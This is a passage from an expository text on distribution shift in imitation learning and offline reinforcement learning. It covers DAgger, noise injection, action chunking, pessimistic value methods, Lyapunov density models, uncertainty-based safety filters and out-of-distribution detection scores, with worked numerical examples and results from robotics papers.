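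An hour's drive has 14,400 steps, so even with $u = 1$ the theory requires on the order of 14,400 rounds, each with unlimited data. In practice, far fewer seem to be enough.

### DAgger in games and on a simulated robot

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a human demonstrator. The controller computed its steering as a weighted sum of the colours in a shrunken image of the screen. The track floats in space, and the researchers counted how many times the kart fell off per lap. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 points.

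More laps by the demonstrator did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover from mistakes. DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, also trains on states that the learner helps to reach, but its final controller switches at random among the policies from every round, some of which are poor. That controller still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

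In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could simulate exactly what would happen next in the game. The policy cloned from its play often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching one and its log therefore had no examples of getting free. Training on more of the planner's play did not help. Under DAgger, Mario got stuck in the early rounds, the planner labelled those states with the actions it would take, and later policies learned to get out of them.

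DAgger's best policy travelled an average of 3,030 units on stages about 4,250 units long, still far from finishing every stage. During its training, the planner chose half of the actions in the second round, a quarter in the third, and so on. A policy trained without this help averaged 2,980 units. Ross and colleagues suggest that training without the planner produced too many near-identical examples of Mario stuck in one place.

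The gain is smaller when a program's own output has little effect on its next input. Ross and colleagues also tested a program that reads handwritten words letter by letter, using its previous guess as part of the input. DAgger raised its accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

These controllers were simple by current standards, but *DreamVLA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a large model that controls a simulated humanoid robot. The table gives success rates across 100 runs on each of four tasks.

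| Training data | Recorded runs | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 200 | 0% | 51% | 59% | 0% |
| One DAgger round | 400 | 17% | 55% | 58% | 1% |
| Two DAgger rounds | 600 | 30% | 54% | 62% | 7% |
| Three DAgger rounds | 800 | 54% | 60% | 69% | 18% |
| Demonstrations only | 800 | 0% | 54% | 57% | 0% |

Quadrupling the demonstrations left performance on tasks A and D at zero, but collecting the same number of runs with DAgger raised it above zero. DAgger's advantage on B and C is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

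### Labelling cost and danger

Twenty rounds of Super Tux Kart needed about 20,000 steering labels, which would take a person only a little over an hour at five labels a second. But the person has to say how they would steer a kart that isn't responding to them. If control instead passes back and forth between the person and the controller, the system can oscillate, and *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that this makes it hard for people to give good corrections.

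Falling off a track in a game does no damage, but on a motorway the first round of DAgger would give control of the car to a policy that might reach the line within four seconds. A common compromise is HG-DAgger ("human-gated"), in which a person watches and takes over when an error becomes visible or seems likely (*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, 2026). *DeMaVLA* (2026) used this approach to train real two-armed robots to fold things, recording human corrections at the points where the robots failed.

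Human-gated methods tend to work well, but *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* points out that during a long takeover the person may move the system far from the states the policy would have reached. The person can also take over too late, so *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* proposes an extended-reality preview that lets the operator correct a movement before the robot makes it.

Another approach is to get more from each human correction. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) uses later policies, trained on such corrections, to label recordings of the robot's earlier runs, so any mistakes those policies make end up in the labels.

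*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no human input after the original demonstrations. The robot practises, learns a model that predicts the results of its actions, and searches for corrections that return it to states like the demonstrator's. On 12 manipulation tasks, it did better than policies cloned from the same demonstrations, and it still did better when the cloned policies had five to ten times as many demonstrations. This saves human time, but the robot still has to make mistakes during practice.

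### Noise in the demonstrations

With noise injection, the demonstrator stays in control throughout. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) describes a 2017 method called DART, which adds noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording so that the log includes the states that follow a disturbed action.

Suppose a device in the careful driver's car adds random steering that moves the car sideways each second, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The road's own pushes have a standard deviation of 0.17 m and the driver still removes half the offset each second, so the offset now has a standard deviation of

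$$\sqrt{\frac{0.17^2 + 0.3^2}{1-0.5^2}} \approx 0.4 \text{ m}$$

About 120 of every 10,000 states now lie beyond 1 m, compared with 0.006 before, and each comes with the driver's correction. The car would also be over the line in about 330 of every 10,000 states, so this is something to do on a test track.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that noise can prevent the exponential growth of errors, even in systems that would be unstable without the demonstrator. In their method, half of the recorded runs are ordinary and half have noise of size $\sigma$ added to the actions. They show that

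$$\text{error over a run} \le C\,\frac{T}{\sigma^2} \times \text{error on the recorded data}$$

Both errors are sums of squares, and $C$ depends on the system but not on the horizon. The demonstrator must be able to recover from disturbances, and the dynamics and policies must be smooth. The noise must also stay below a limit that depends on how smooth the dynamics and policies are, not on how accurate the policy is.

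This works because a policy's mistakes are errors in its actions, so noise in the actions pushes the system in the same directions as those mistakes later will. The examples also spread most widely in directions where a small push grows quickly. In the pair of systems that produced identical demonstrations, the log had no examples of what to do when $p$ was not zero. If noise moved $p$ to, say, 0.1 while $q$ was zero, the demonstrator would choose $a = -0.12$ in system 1 and $a = 0.095$ in system 2, and the policy could learn which correction was right.

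The log must store the action the demonstrator intended, without the added noise. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, training on the noisy actions gave disastrous results at a noise level where training on the intended actions worked well. The data should also include runs without noise, because noise in a nonlinear system shifts the average path as well as spreading paths around it. A policy trained only on noisy runs can therefore be slightly wrong however well it fits them.

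Zhang and colleagues injected noise and collected all their data at once, without running the learned policy during collection. This still did about as well as DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than either, partly because the early policies that DAgger runs were so poor. They caution that equal noise in every direction may not suit robots doing very delicate work. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* instead calibrates the noise offline to the policy that will use the data.

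### Demonstrations that are already spread out

Simchowitz and colleagues, who proved the exponential results, also give conditions under which plain behaviour cloning's error over a run grows only in proportion to the horizon. The demonstrator must recover from disturbances, and the policies must be smooth. At every step after the first, the demonstrator's states must also have a density whose logarithm changes only gradually over some convex region, and states outside that region or close to its edge must be rare.

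The condition on the density prevents the data from ending abruptly. If the density falls off slowly, states near a common state are also fairly common, so a policy with a low average error can't be badly wrong there. The demonstrations with $p$ fixed at exactly zero don't meet this condition, because they contain no states where $p$ is even slightly different from zero.

Wind and bumps may therefore make a driving log more useful by spreading out the states it records. But the spread has to cover every direction in which the state can vary, which is hard to achieve for a robot with many joints. Zhang and colleagues require noise only in the directions that the actions can affect.

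### Committing to several actions

Action chunking changes how the policy acts without changing the training data. The policy outputs several actions from one observation, and the robot carries them all out before the policy receives another. This can keep the robot closer to the states the training data covers.

In the same two systems, the trouble came from a copied action that responded to $q$ and so cancelled the pull that would have brought $p$ back. Actions fixed in advance can't respond to $q$, so the pull remains. In system 2, a small gap in $p$ then shrinks by 5% a step. In system 1, it first grows to about 1.6 times its original size, but from the 19th step on it is smaller than at the start. The best compromise that responded at every step would have let the gap grow fourfold by then.

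Zhang and colleagues prove that in a stable system, action chunks above a minimum length keep the error over a run within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the run is. They assume that the chosen actions would keep the system stable under some model of the dynamics, which may be wrong.

The argument fails if the system isn't stable, because nothing corrects a gap while the policy acts without new observations. If a balanced pole's tilt grows by 10% a step, it is 4.6 times as large after a chunk of 16 actions. Chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, which lacks this stability. It greatly improved success on a difficult simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. In that task, each action was a target position, and a low-level controller steadily pulled the arm towards it. Predicting several actions but executing only the first improved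 success much less.

Stability is probably not the whole explanation, because in Goyal's replayed action sequences a disturbance clearly grew more often than it clearly shrank.

Lazzati and colleagues found that on a set of 90 simulated tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from an old observation did as well as chunking. People's actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier, perhaps because people react with a delay. An old observation also predates the policy's latest mistakes. In other settings a fixed delay did worse than chunking, but switching at random between delays matched it, much as averaging several models can beat using one. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* adds that controllers trained by reinforcement learning do best when they take new observations as often as possible, so the benefit of chunking seems specific to imitation.

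### Logs that misrepresent the demonstrator

Sometimes the log doesn't even match the demonstrator's own state distribution. A camera may record more often in one room than in another, or some recordings may stop early. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, address this by reweighting the records. Their method, DrilDICE, looks for the policy $\pi$ that does best under the least favourable plausible state distribution $d$:

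$$\min_\pi \max_d \; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big] - \lambda\, D(d \,\|\, d_{\text{log}})$$

Here $\ell$ is the policy's loss in state $s$. The second term penalizes $d$, with strength $\lambda$, for moving away from the distribution in the log. The distribution $d$ must also be one that some policy could produce, given the starting states and the dynamics. Without the penalty and this constraint, the least favourable distribution would put all its weight on the state where the policy's loss is highest.

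Seo and colleagues report that DrilDICE outperforms earlier methods that use only recorded data when the log is skewed like this. Reweighting can compensate if a driver's log contains one bend where it should contain ten, but not if someone has deleted every overtaking manoeuvre, because it only changes how much each recorded example counts.

### Coverage depends on the policy

A log can't permanently cover the states a controller will reach, because retraining changes the controller and therefore the states it reaches. This is why DAgger collects data in repeated rounds. Some of the early data, such as states where Mario is stuck against a wall, becomes less relevant as the policy improves.

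The noisy driving log, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, covers the clumsier policy from earlier quite well. At 1 m, that policy's density is about 2.5 times the noisy log's, compared with 14,500 times the density in the careful driver's original log. A still clumsier policy, with a standard deviation of 1 m, has a density at 2 m that is again 14,500 times the noisy log's.

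## Can a controller be kept within its training distribution?

Better data brings the training distribution closer to the states a controller will reach. Engineers can also restrict the controller to states and actions that the data already covers. This restriction matters most when a controller searches for the best action instead of copying a demonstrator, because the search tends to find actions whose value a learned model overestimates.

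### Model exploitation

Suppose the engineers use the careful driver's log to fit a model of the car's dynamics, which predicts the next state from the current state and the steering angle. A planner then tries out many steering sequences in the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result. The log contains almost no sharp turns, so the model may predict results for them that are far too good or far too bad. Because the planner chooses the best prediction, it readily picks sharp turns whose results the model overestimates. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) calls this *model exploitation* and warns that it can lead to catastrophic actions.

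In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two regions, but the images never showed the car inside one of them. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the car in the predicted images jumped to a safe spot outside it. A planner that relied on these predictions would treat the region as harmless.

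A small calculation shows how easily this happens. A controller has ten actions to choose from. One is familiar, and the model correctly rates it 1. The other nine never occur in the data and are truly worth 0, but the model's ratings for them contain independent errors from a standard normal distribution. The controller picks the action with the highest rating. The probability that all nine unseen actions have ratings below 1 is

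$$\Phi(1)^9 \approx 0.841^9 \approx 0.21$$

where $\Phi(1)$ is the probability that a standard normal value is below 1. The controller therefore picks an unseen action about 79% of the time. On average, its chosen action has a rating of 1.55 and a true value of 0.21.

The model's rating of each action is correct on average, so the bias comes from choosing the action with the highest rating. A more accurate model helps, but searching over more actions can cancel the benefit. With errors half as large, the controller picks an unseen action 19% of the time when there are nine unseen actions and 90% of the time when there are 100.

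### Learning from fixed data

Model exploitation is a central problem in *offline reinforcement learning*. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) defines this as learning an effective policy from a dataset collected in advance. The data consist of states, actions, rewards and next states. Offline reinforcement learning, unlike behaviour cloning, usually aims to do better than whoever produced the data, so the policy must sometimes choose different actions from theirs.

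Many methods estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. The standard update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the recorded next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually just below 1. The maximum covers every possible action in $s'$, including those nobody tried there. If $s'$ is the state with ten actions, the update will on average use a value of 1.55 for it, although its best action is worth 1. The excess becomes part of the value of the action that led to $s'$, and later updates pass it further back.

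A system that can act would try the overrated action, receive a reward of 0 and lower the action's rating. Some methods for such systems raise uncertain values to encourage exploration. A system limited to fixed data can't correct itself this way, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that raising uncertain values then produces policies that confidently choose actions with little support in the data.

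### One-step constraints

The common remedies judge each action separately:

- **Staying near recorded actions.** The policy is free to choose only among actions like those in the data, or pays a penalty for departing from them. In the ten-action example, this leaves just the familiar action.
- **Pessimistic values.** The update subtracts an amount $\Gamma(s,a)$ that is larger where the data are sparser. In practice, according to *A Tutorial* (2025), many algorithms take the lowest value from several networks. Another option, conservative Q-learning, directly trains the network to keep its values low.
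- **Ensemble disagreement.** Engineers train several models on the same data. The models tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere, so the engineers penalise actions on which they differ.

A short argument shows what pessimism can guarantee. Let $R(a)$ be the true value of action $a$, and let $L(a)$ be a lower bound on it. Choose the action $\hat a$ with the highest lower bound, and call the truly best action $a^*$. Then

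$$R(\hat a) \ge L(\hat a) \ge L(a^*)$$

so the loss is at most $R(a^*) - L(a^*)$, the uncertainty about the best action. Uncertainty about the other actions doesn't matter. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) extends this from single choices to whole policies: a pessimistic algorithm can compete with any policy that the data cover well. The guarantee says little if the data don't cover any good policy.

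Pessimism can also make a controller reject a better action because it is unfamiliar. If the controller in the ten-action example subtracts 2 from the rating of every unseen action, it wrongly picks one only about 1% of the time. But if one of the unseen actions were truly worth 3, its rating would beat the familiar action's only half the time, compared with 98% without the penalty.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, measured this trade-off on simulated robots. Their method trains 100 dynamics models, then trains a policy with a memory on runs predicted by these models. It normally doesn't penalise disagreement between the models, so they added penalties of various strengths. The table gives average normalised scores, where higher is better.

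| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (D4RL, 12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running, narrower data (NeoRL, 9 datasets) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Handling objects (Adroit, 3 datasets) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze (AntMaze, 4 datasets) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

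The penalty didn't help on average, but it helped greatly on some datasets. On a medium-quality dataset for a one-legged hopping robot, the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8. Heavy penalties made results significantly worse on six of eight low-quality datasets.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the reason with a choice between two slot machines. All the data come from one machine, which pays out half the time. The models disagreed roughly ten times as much about the untried machine, so a heavy penalty makes the agent choose the familiar one forever. Without a penalty, the agent briefly tries the other machine and keeps whichever pays better. It loses a little if the untried machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better, so the trial is worthwhile, but trying unfamiliar actions is much less attractive when a bad trial puts a car into a barrier.

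Even without the penalty, the method stops a predicted run once disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the training data. A much stricter limit, which 10% of the training data would exceed, reduced the average D4RL score from 80.1 to 22.5. A stricter limit makes predicted runs shorter, and shorter runs depend more on the estimated value of the state where they end. That estimate is prone to the same upward bias as the 1.55 above.

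The best penalty-based or otherwise conservative method still had a higher average score, 83.6, on D4RL's walking and running tasks. But Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing the finished policies in the real task, as is common in the field. Jackson and colleagues object that papers differ in how much of this testing they do and often don't report the amount, which makes their scores hard to compare. Engineers who can't safely test a robot also can't use such tests to choose the strength of a penalty.

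### Familiar states with no familiar way out

A familiar action can lead to a state where every available action is unfamiliar. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) compares this to a drone flying towards a tree. If the drone only tries to avoid crashing in the next time step, it keeps flying straight until it is too close to turn. Kang calls a state *irrecoverable* if it is acceptable in itself but leads to an unacceptable one whatever the controller does.

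Control theory deals with irrecoverable states through *control-invariant sets*. A set of states is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some sequence of actions keeps the system in the set forever. Suppose a balanced pole's tilt grows by 10% each step, and a motor can then reduce it by up to half a degree. At 5 degrees, the tilt grows to 5.5 and the motor brings it back to 5, so tilts of up to 5 degrees form a control-invariant set.

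The motor cannot always keep the tilt within 10 degrees, even if it starts there. From 6 degrees, the tilt grows to at least 6.1 degrees, then 6.21, and so on, passing 10 degrees on the 17th step. Under a rule that only requires the next tilt to be at most 10 degrees, the controller would have an acceptable action for 16 steps and then none.

Finding such sets usually requires known dynamics and a list of forbidden states. Kang and colleagues instead aim to avoid low data density, and learn from the data which actions lead to it.

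### Lyapunov density models

Let $P(s,a)$ be the density of state-action pairs in the training distribution, and let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$. For a chosen level $c$, the in-distribution set is

$$\mathcal{D}_c = \{(s,a) : P(s,a) \ge c\}$$

This definition is based on density, so it depends on the choice of coordinates and threshold. It covers actions as well as states, because a familiar state with an unfamiliar action is still an unfamiliar input to a dynamics model.

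A controller can be inside $\mathcal{D}_c$ but unable to stay there. A *Lyapunov density model* (LDM) assigns each state-action pair a number $G(s,a)$ that takes the future into account. It is named after Lyapunov functions, which control theorists use to prove that a system can stay near a resting point. A control Lyapunov function assigns each state an "energy" that the controller can always keep from rising. In an LDM, low energy means high data density.

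To calculate $G$, start with $G(s,a) = -\log P(s,a)$, which is large where data are rare, and repeatedly apply the update

$$G(s,a) \leftarrow \max\left\{-\log P(s,a),\; \min_{a'} G\big(f(s,a),a'\big)\right\}$$

The first term measures how rare the current pair is. The second is the smallest $G$ available at the next state, so it measures the rarity of the best continuation. Taking the larger one keeps a record of the rarest pair the controller will have to pass through. Each round looks one step further ahead. Where the values settle, they equal

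$$G(s_0,a_0) = \min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\;\max_{t\ge 0}\; -\log P(s_t,a_t)$$

In other words, $e^{-G}$ is the highest density level that the controller can stay at or above forever after taking $a_0$ in $s_0$.

To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the current pair satisfies $G(s,a) \le -\log c$. By the update, $G(s,a)$ is at least as large as the smallest $G$ at the next state, so some next action also satisfies the condition. The same argument applies at every later step. Since $G$ is never smaller than $-\log P$, every pair along the way has a density of at least $c$. The pairs with $G \le -\log c$ therefore form a control-invariant set inside $\mathcal{D}_c$. It is the largest such set, so the rule is no more restrictive than the guarantee requires.

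### A small example

From state A, the controller can take action 1, which has a density of 0.30 and leads to state B, or action 2, which has a density of 0.20 and leads to state C. B and C each have only one action, which returns to the same state and has a density of 0.01 at B and 0.15 at C. The rest of the data comes from other states. Let $c = 0.1$, so that $-\log c = 2.30$.

| State and action | Density | $G$ at the start | $G$ after one update | One-step rule | LDM rule |
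|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, action 1 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 4.61 | allowed | forbidden |
| A, action 2 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.90 | allowed | allowed |
| B, only action | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.61 | forbidden | forbidden |
| C, only action | 0.15 | 1.90 | 1.90 | allowed | allowed |

The one-step rule allows both actions at A. If action 1 is predicted to give more reward, the controller takes it and is then stuck at B, where the data doesn't support any action. The LDM rule allows only action 2 at A. A second update doesn't change these values, so they are final.

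Changing the threshold would not fix the one-step rule, because any threshold that forbids action 1, which has a density of 0.30, also forbids action 2. A controller that took the most familiar action would also choose action 1.

### Planning with the constraint

Kang and colleagues tested a planner that uses a learned dynamics model to predict the results of randomly generated action sequences. The planner discards any sequence that violates $G \le -\log c$, chooses the remaining one with the highest predicted reward, carries out its first action and plans again. If no sequence satisfies the constraint, a backup policy trained to choose actions with low $G$ takes over.

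Looking two steps ahead with an ordinary density constraint would also solve the small example. But Kang and colleagues prove that any planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead will fail on some data distribution. In their construction, the states are whole numbers, the controller starts at 0, and moving right earns reward. For a planner that looks ten steps ahead, the data contain steps left from 0 down to −10 and steps right from 0 up to 10, each with a density of 1/22. At −10, staying put also has a density of 1/22. At 10, a total density of 1/22 is spread over so many actions that each is extremely rare.

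A plan of ten steps to the right ends on arrival at 10, so it uses only familiar pairs, and the planner takes the first step. From state 1, the data contain only steps to the right, so the controller no longer has a familiar way back. With the LDM constraint, the controller goes left and can stay at −10 indefinitely, even if the planner looks only one step ahead.

The data determine how much freedom the constraint leaves the controller. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple system that spirals outwards unless a controller steadies it. Only a tiny part of the dense region was control-invariant when the data came from random actions centred on zero, but most of it was when the data came from a noisy controller that steadied the system. A log with plenty of corrections therefore gives the controller a larger region it can stay within.

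### Hopper, lunar lander and glucose

Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks:

- **Hopper.** A one-legged robot has to reach one of five target positions. The data are about 8.5 million steps from skilled controllers, with random noise added to their actions.
- **Lunar lander.** A spacecraft has to land on one of two pads without crashing. The data are about 1.65 million steps from a noisy expert that landed in many different places.
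- **Glucose.** A controller gives a simulated patient insulin to keep their blood glucose near a target. The data are a million steps from a standard controller.

The researchers trained the dynamics model and the constraint on the same dataset. They compared the LDM with a one-step density constraint, a limit on the disagreement between five dynamics models, and no constraint. They ran each method with five random seeds and reported the median reward at each method's best threshold. The LDM did best on all three tasks, the two one-step constraints came next, and the planner without a constraint rarely succeeded.

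It is hard to tell whether a whole run stayed in distribution, so the researchers used failures, such as the hopper falling over or glucose reaching a dangerous level, as a proxy. Most states in the data are not failures, so a failure suggests that the system has left the training distribution. The proxy is imperfect because a controller can also reach unfamiliar states without failing. For the hopper and the lander, the researchers also manually labelled the points where runs ended early as low-density when they trained the LDM. The density baseline seems to have used the original densities, so this extra information about failure may explain part of the LDM's advantage.

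The planner also had a horizon of only one step in all three tasks. A density constraint is weakest at that horizon, and a longer one might have narrowed the gap.

The hopper's behavior depended on the threshold. With a loose constraint, the planner exploited errors in the model and the hopper fell over. With a very strict one, the hopper stood still, which kept it in distribution but didn't get it to the target. At a threshold in between, it hopped to the target. Kang and colleagues describe the threshold as something the user can adjust, but their comparison used the best setting for each method, which they had to run the controllers to find.

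### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee assumes that $G$ is correct. In practice, a network learns $G$ from the same limited data as everything else, so $G$ can also be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. The LDM could then underestimate the danger of an unfamiliar action, and the planner would exploit that error. To make this less likely, Kang and colleagues added a term from conservative Q-learning, one of the one-step remedies, to the LDM's training.

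They also prove that small learning errors weaken the guarantee without destroying it. If the density model is exact and looking more than $K$ steps ahead changes nothing, the controller can keep to densities that satisfy

$$\log P(s_t,a_t) \ge \log c - \frac{R K \varepsilon}{c}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error in fitting $G$, and $R$ is the most by which the density can multiply between the start of a run and any later point. With $c = 0.1$, $R = 2$, $K = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the guaranteed density falls from 0.1 to 0.037. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it falls to about 0.000005, which guarantees almost nothing.

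*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) tested two sets for robot control that a neural network had learned and that were supposed to be control-invariant. In almost 1% of the sampled states, the solver couldn't find a way to satisfy the invariance condition. A controller that runs for thousands of steps may well reach such states.

The LDM guarantee also assumes that the state and action determine the next state exactly, which is not true in the toy lane-keeping example, where the road pushes the car sideways at random. Suppose the engineers want to keep the offset below 0.65 m, where the careful driver's density falls to about 0.01 per metre. From 0.65 m, the driver's usual correction brings the car back to 0.325 m, but the next push still carries it beyond 0.65 m about 3% of the time. The pushes are normally distributed and have no maximum size, so no policy could keep the car inside that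 range forever.

Finally, a familiar input doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they use the density condition because it is simple and common in earlier work. An LDM doesn't detect errors that the dynamics model makes in the middle of its training distribution.

### Choosing among imagined runs

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) applies the idea to an already trained policy without changing its parameters. The policy is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it chooses actions based on a sequence of earlier states and actions. Before acting, the policy generates several imagined runs. The method finds the rarest state-action pair in each run, picks the run where that pair is least rare, and gives the policy a segment of that run as an example to continue from. The policy then generates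 more imagined runs from this example, and the method picks a new segment from the run that best meets an LDM-like condition.

In simulation, the method reduced the share of runs that ended early in failure from 20% to 10% for a humanoid robot trained on expert data, and from 97% to 87% for one trained on mediocre data. A hopper trained on mediocre data failed every time, with or without the method. Han and colleagues also tested a policy on 12 navigation and pushing tasks with hazards, using training data that included a penalty for each unsafe action. The policy's average penalty was within the limit on three tasks without the method and on nine with it.

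The method does not use those costs when it chooses among runs. Han and colleagues attribute its success to the data, in which experts mostly stay in safe regions, so familiar behaviour tends to be safe. If the data came from reckless drivers, the method would presumably favour reckless driving.

### Treating uncertainty as a failure

Density is hard to estimate when the inputs are camera images. Seo and colleagues instead measure how much an ensemble of models disagrees about the next state. Their method, UNISafe, treats a prediction as a failure if the disagreement exceeds a threshold set from held-out training data. It then works backwards from these failures, and from known ones such as a toppled block, with an update that is essentially

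$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

Here $z$ is the model's internal summary of the state, $z'$ is the summary of the next state, and $\ell$ is negative for a failure of either kind. This is the LDM update with the signs reversed and uncertainty in place of low density. When another policy proposes an action that would make $V$ too low, UNISafe replaces it with the safest action it can find.

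The method has to judge the action together with the state. In the example of the car that jumped out of danger, the predicted state was ordinary, and only the step that led to it was strange. On a simple driving task, a check on the density of predicted states alone correctly identified only 56% of the cases in one of the two classes (safe or unsafe), compared with 87% when the check included the action.

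Seo and colleagues also had a simulated robot arm pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. They ran each method from 1,000 starting positions.

| Safety filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and low density | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Known failures and ensemble disagreement (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% |
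| Known failures and a measure that doesn't separate disagreement from ordinary randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The last filter had the fewest failures but left the task unfinished in more than a quarter of runs, much like the hopper that stood still. Two methods that used pessimistic values but didn't measure uncertainty failed in 33% and 41% of runs. In a test with a real robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with a filter that covered only known failures.

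### When the models agree on the wrong answer

Ensemble disagreement reveals an error only if the models make different mistakes. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained models on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The models' predictions still agreed, because their training data contained no information about the zone. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

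Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with the sensor readings a moment later. It then uses the lowest safety value among all states near the next prediction, where "near" means within roughly the size of recent errors. The filter rarely intervenes while the model is accurate, but intervenes more readily as errors grow. In the slippery zone, it steered the car away in time.

Cao and Bansal then compared the methods on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Timing changes and delayed observations made the model less accurate. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, because it treated so many states as unfamiliar and therefore unsafe. Cao and Bansal's method had the highest success rate. On a real arm carrying a tomato in a dustpan, with delayed observations, their method prevented twice as many failures as the best competing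 method.

A filter based on observed errors also cannot intervene until the model has started making them, whereas an LDM can rule out an action before the controller has ever tried it. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and say that it gives no formal guarantee of safety.

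## Can a system detect that an input is out of distribution?

Most OOD detection works like the safety filters in the previous section, which take over when a number, such as the disagreement among several models, passes a limit. A detector computes a *score* for each input, which is meant to be higher for less familiar inputs, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a *threshold*. Engineers usually have to choose both the score and the threshold without examples of the inputs they want to catch.

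### True and false alarms

For the lane-keeping car, a detector can use the distance from the centre of the lane as its score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose it is meant to detect when the clumsier policy, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, has replaced the careful driver, with 0.2 m. The *true positive rate* is the share of OOD inputs that trigger an alarm, and the *false positive rate* is the share of in-distribution inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

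| Threshold | False positive rate (careful driver) | True positive rate (clumsier policy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 32% | 69% |
| 0.4 m | 4.6% | 42% |
| 0.5 m | 1.2% | 32% |
| 0.65 m | 0.12% | 19% |

Plotting one rate against the other for every possible threshold gives the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). The area under it, or *AUROC*, equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. Here the AUROC is

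$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.76$$

No other score based on a single offset can do better, because ranking offsets by distance from the centre gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood ratio. The two distributions overlap, and the careful driver also visits most of the clumsier policy's states.

AUROC summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors for a simulated humanoid robot. The best of the earlier methods had an AUROC of 0.77, but at a threshold that stopped only 0.5% of normal runs, it caught 38% of the runs with faults. The monitor introduced in *RAPT* had an AUROC of 0.92 and caught 72%.

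### How detectors compute a score

The simplest out-of-distribution score for a classifier is its lack of confidence, measured as one minus the highest probability it gives to any class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise this whole family of detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, but note that this score is still among the best on standard benchmarks.

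Another approach uses the features that the network computes just before its final layer. Let $e(x)$ be the features of input $x$, $\mu_c$ the average features of class $c$ in training, and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. The *Mahalanobis* score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured relative to that variation:

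$$s(x) = \min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose a class has two features, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 20. The second is much larger because these two features rarely move in opposite directions.

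A detector can also estimate the density of the training inputs with a generative model and flag inputs whose density is low. Or it can train several classifiers on the same data and measure their disagreement. If $H$ is the entropy of a prediction and $\bar p$ is the average of the $M$ classifiers' predictions $p_m$, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \text{disagreement}$$

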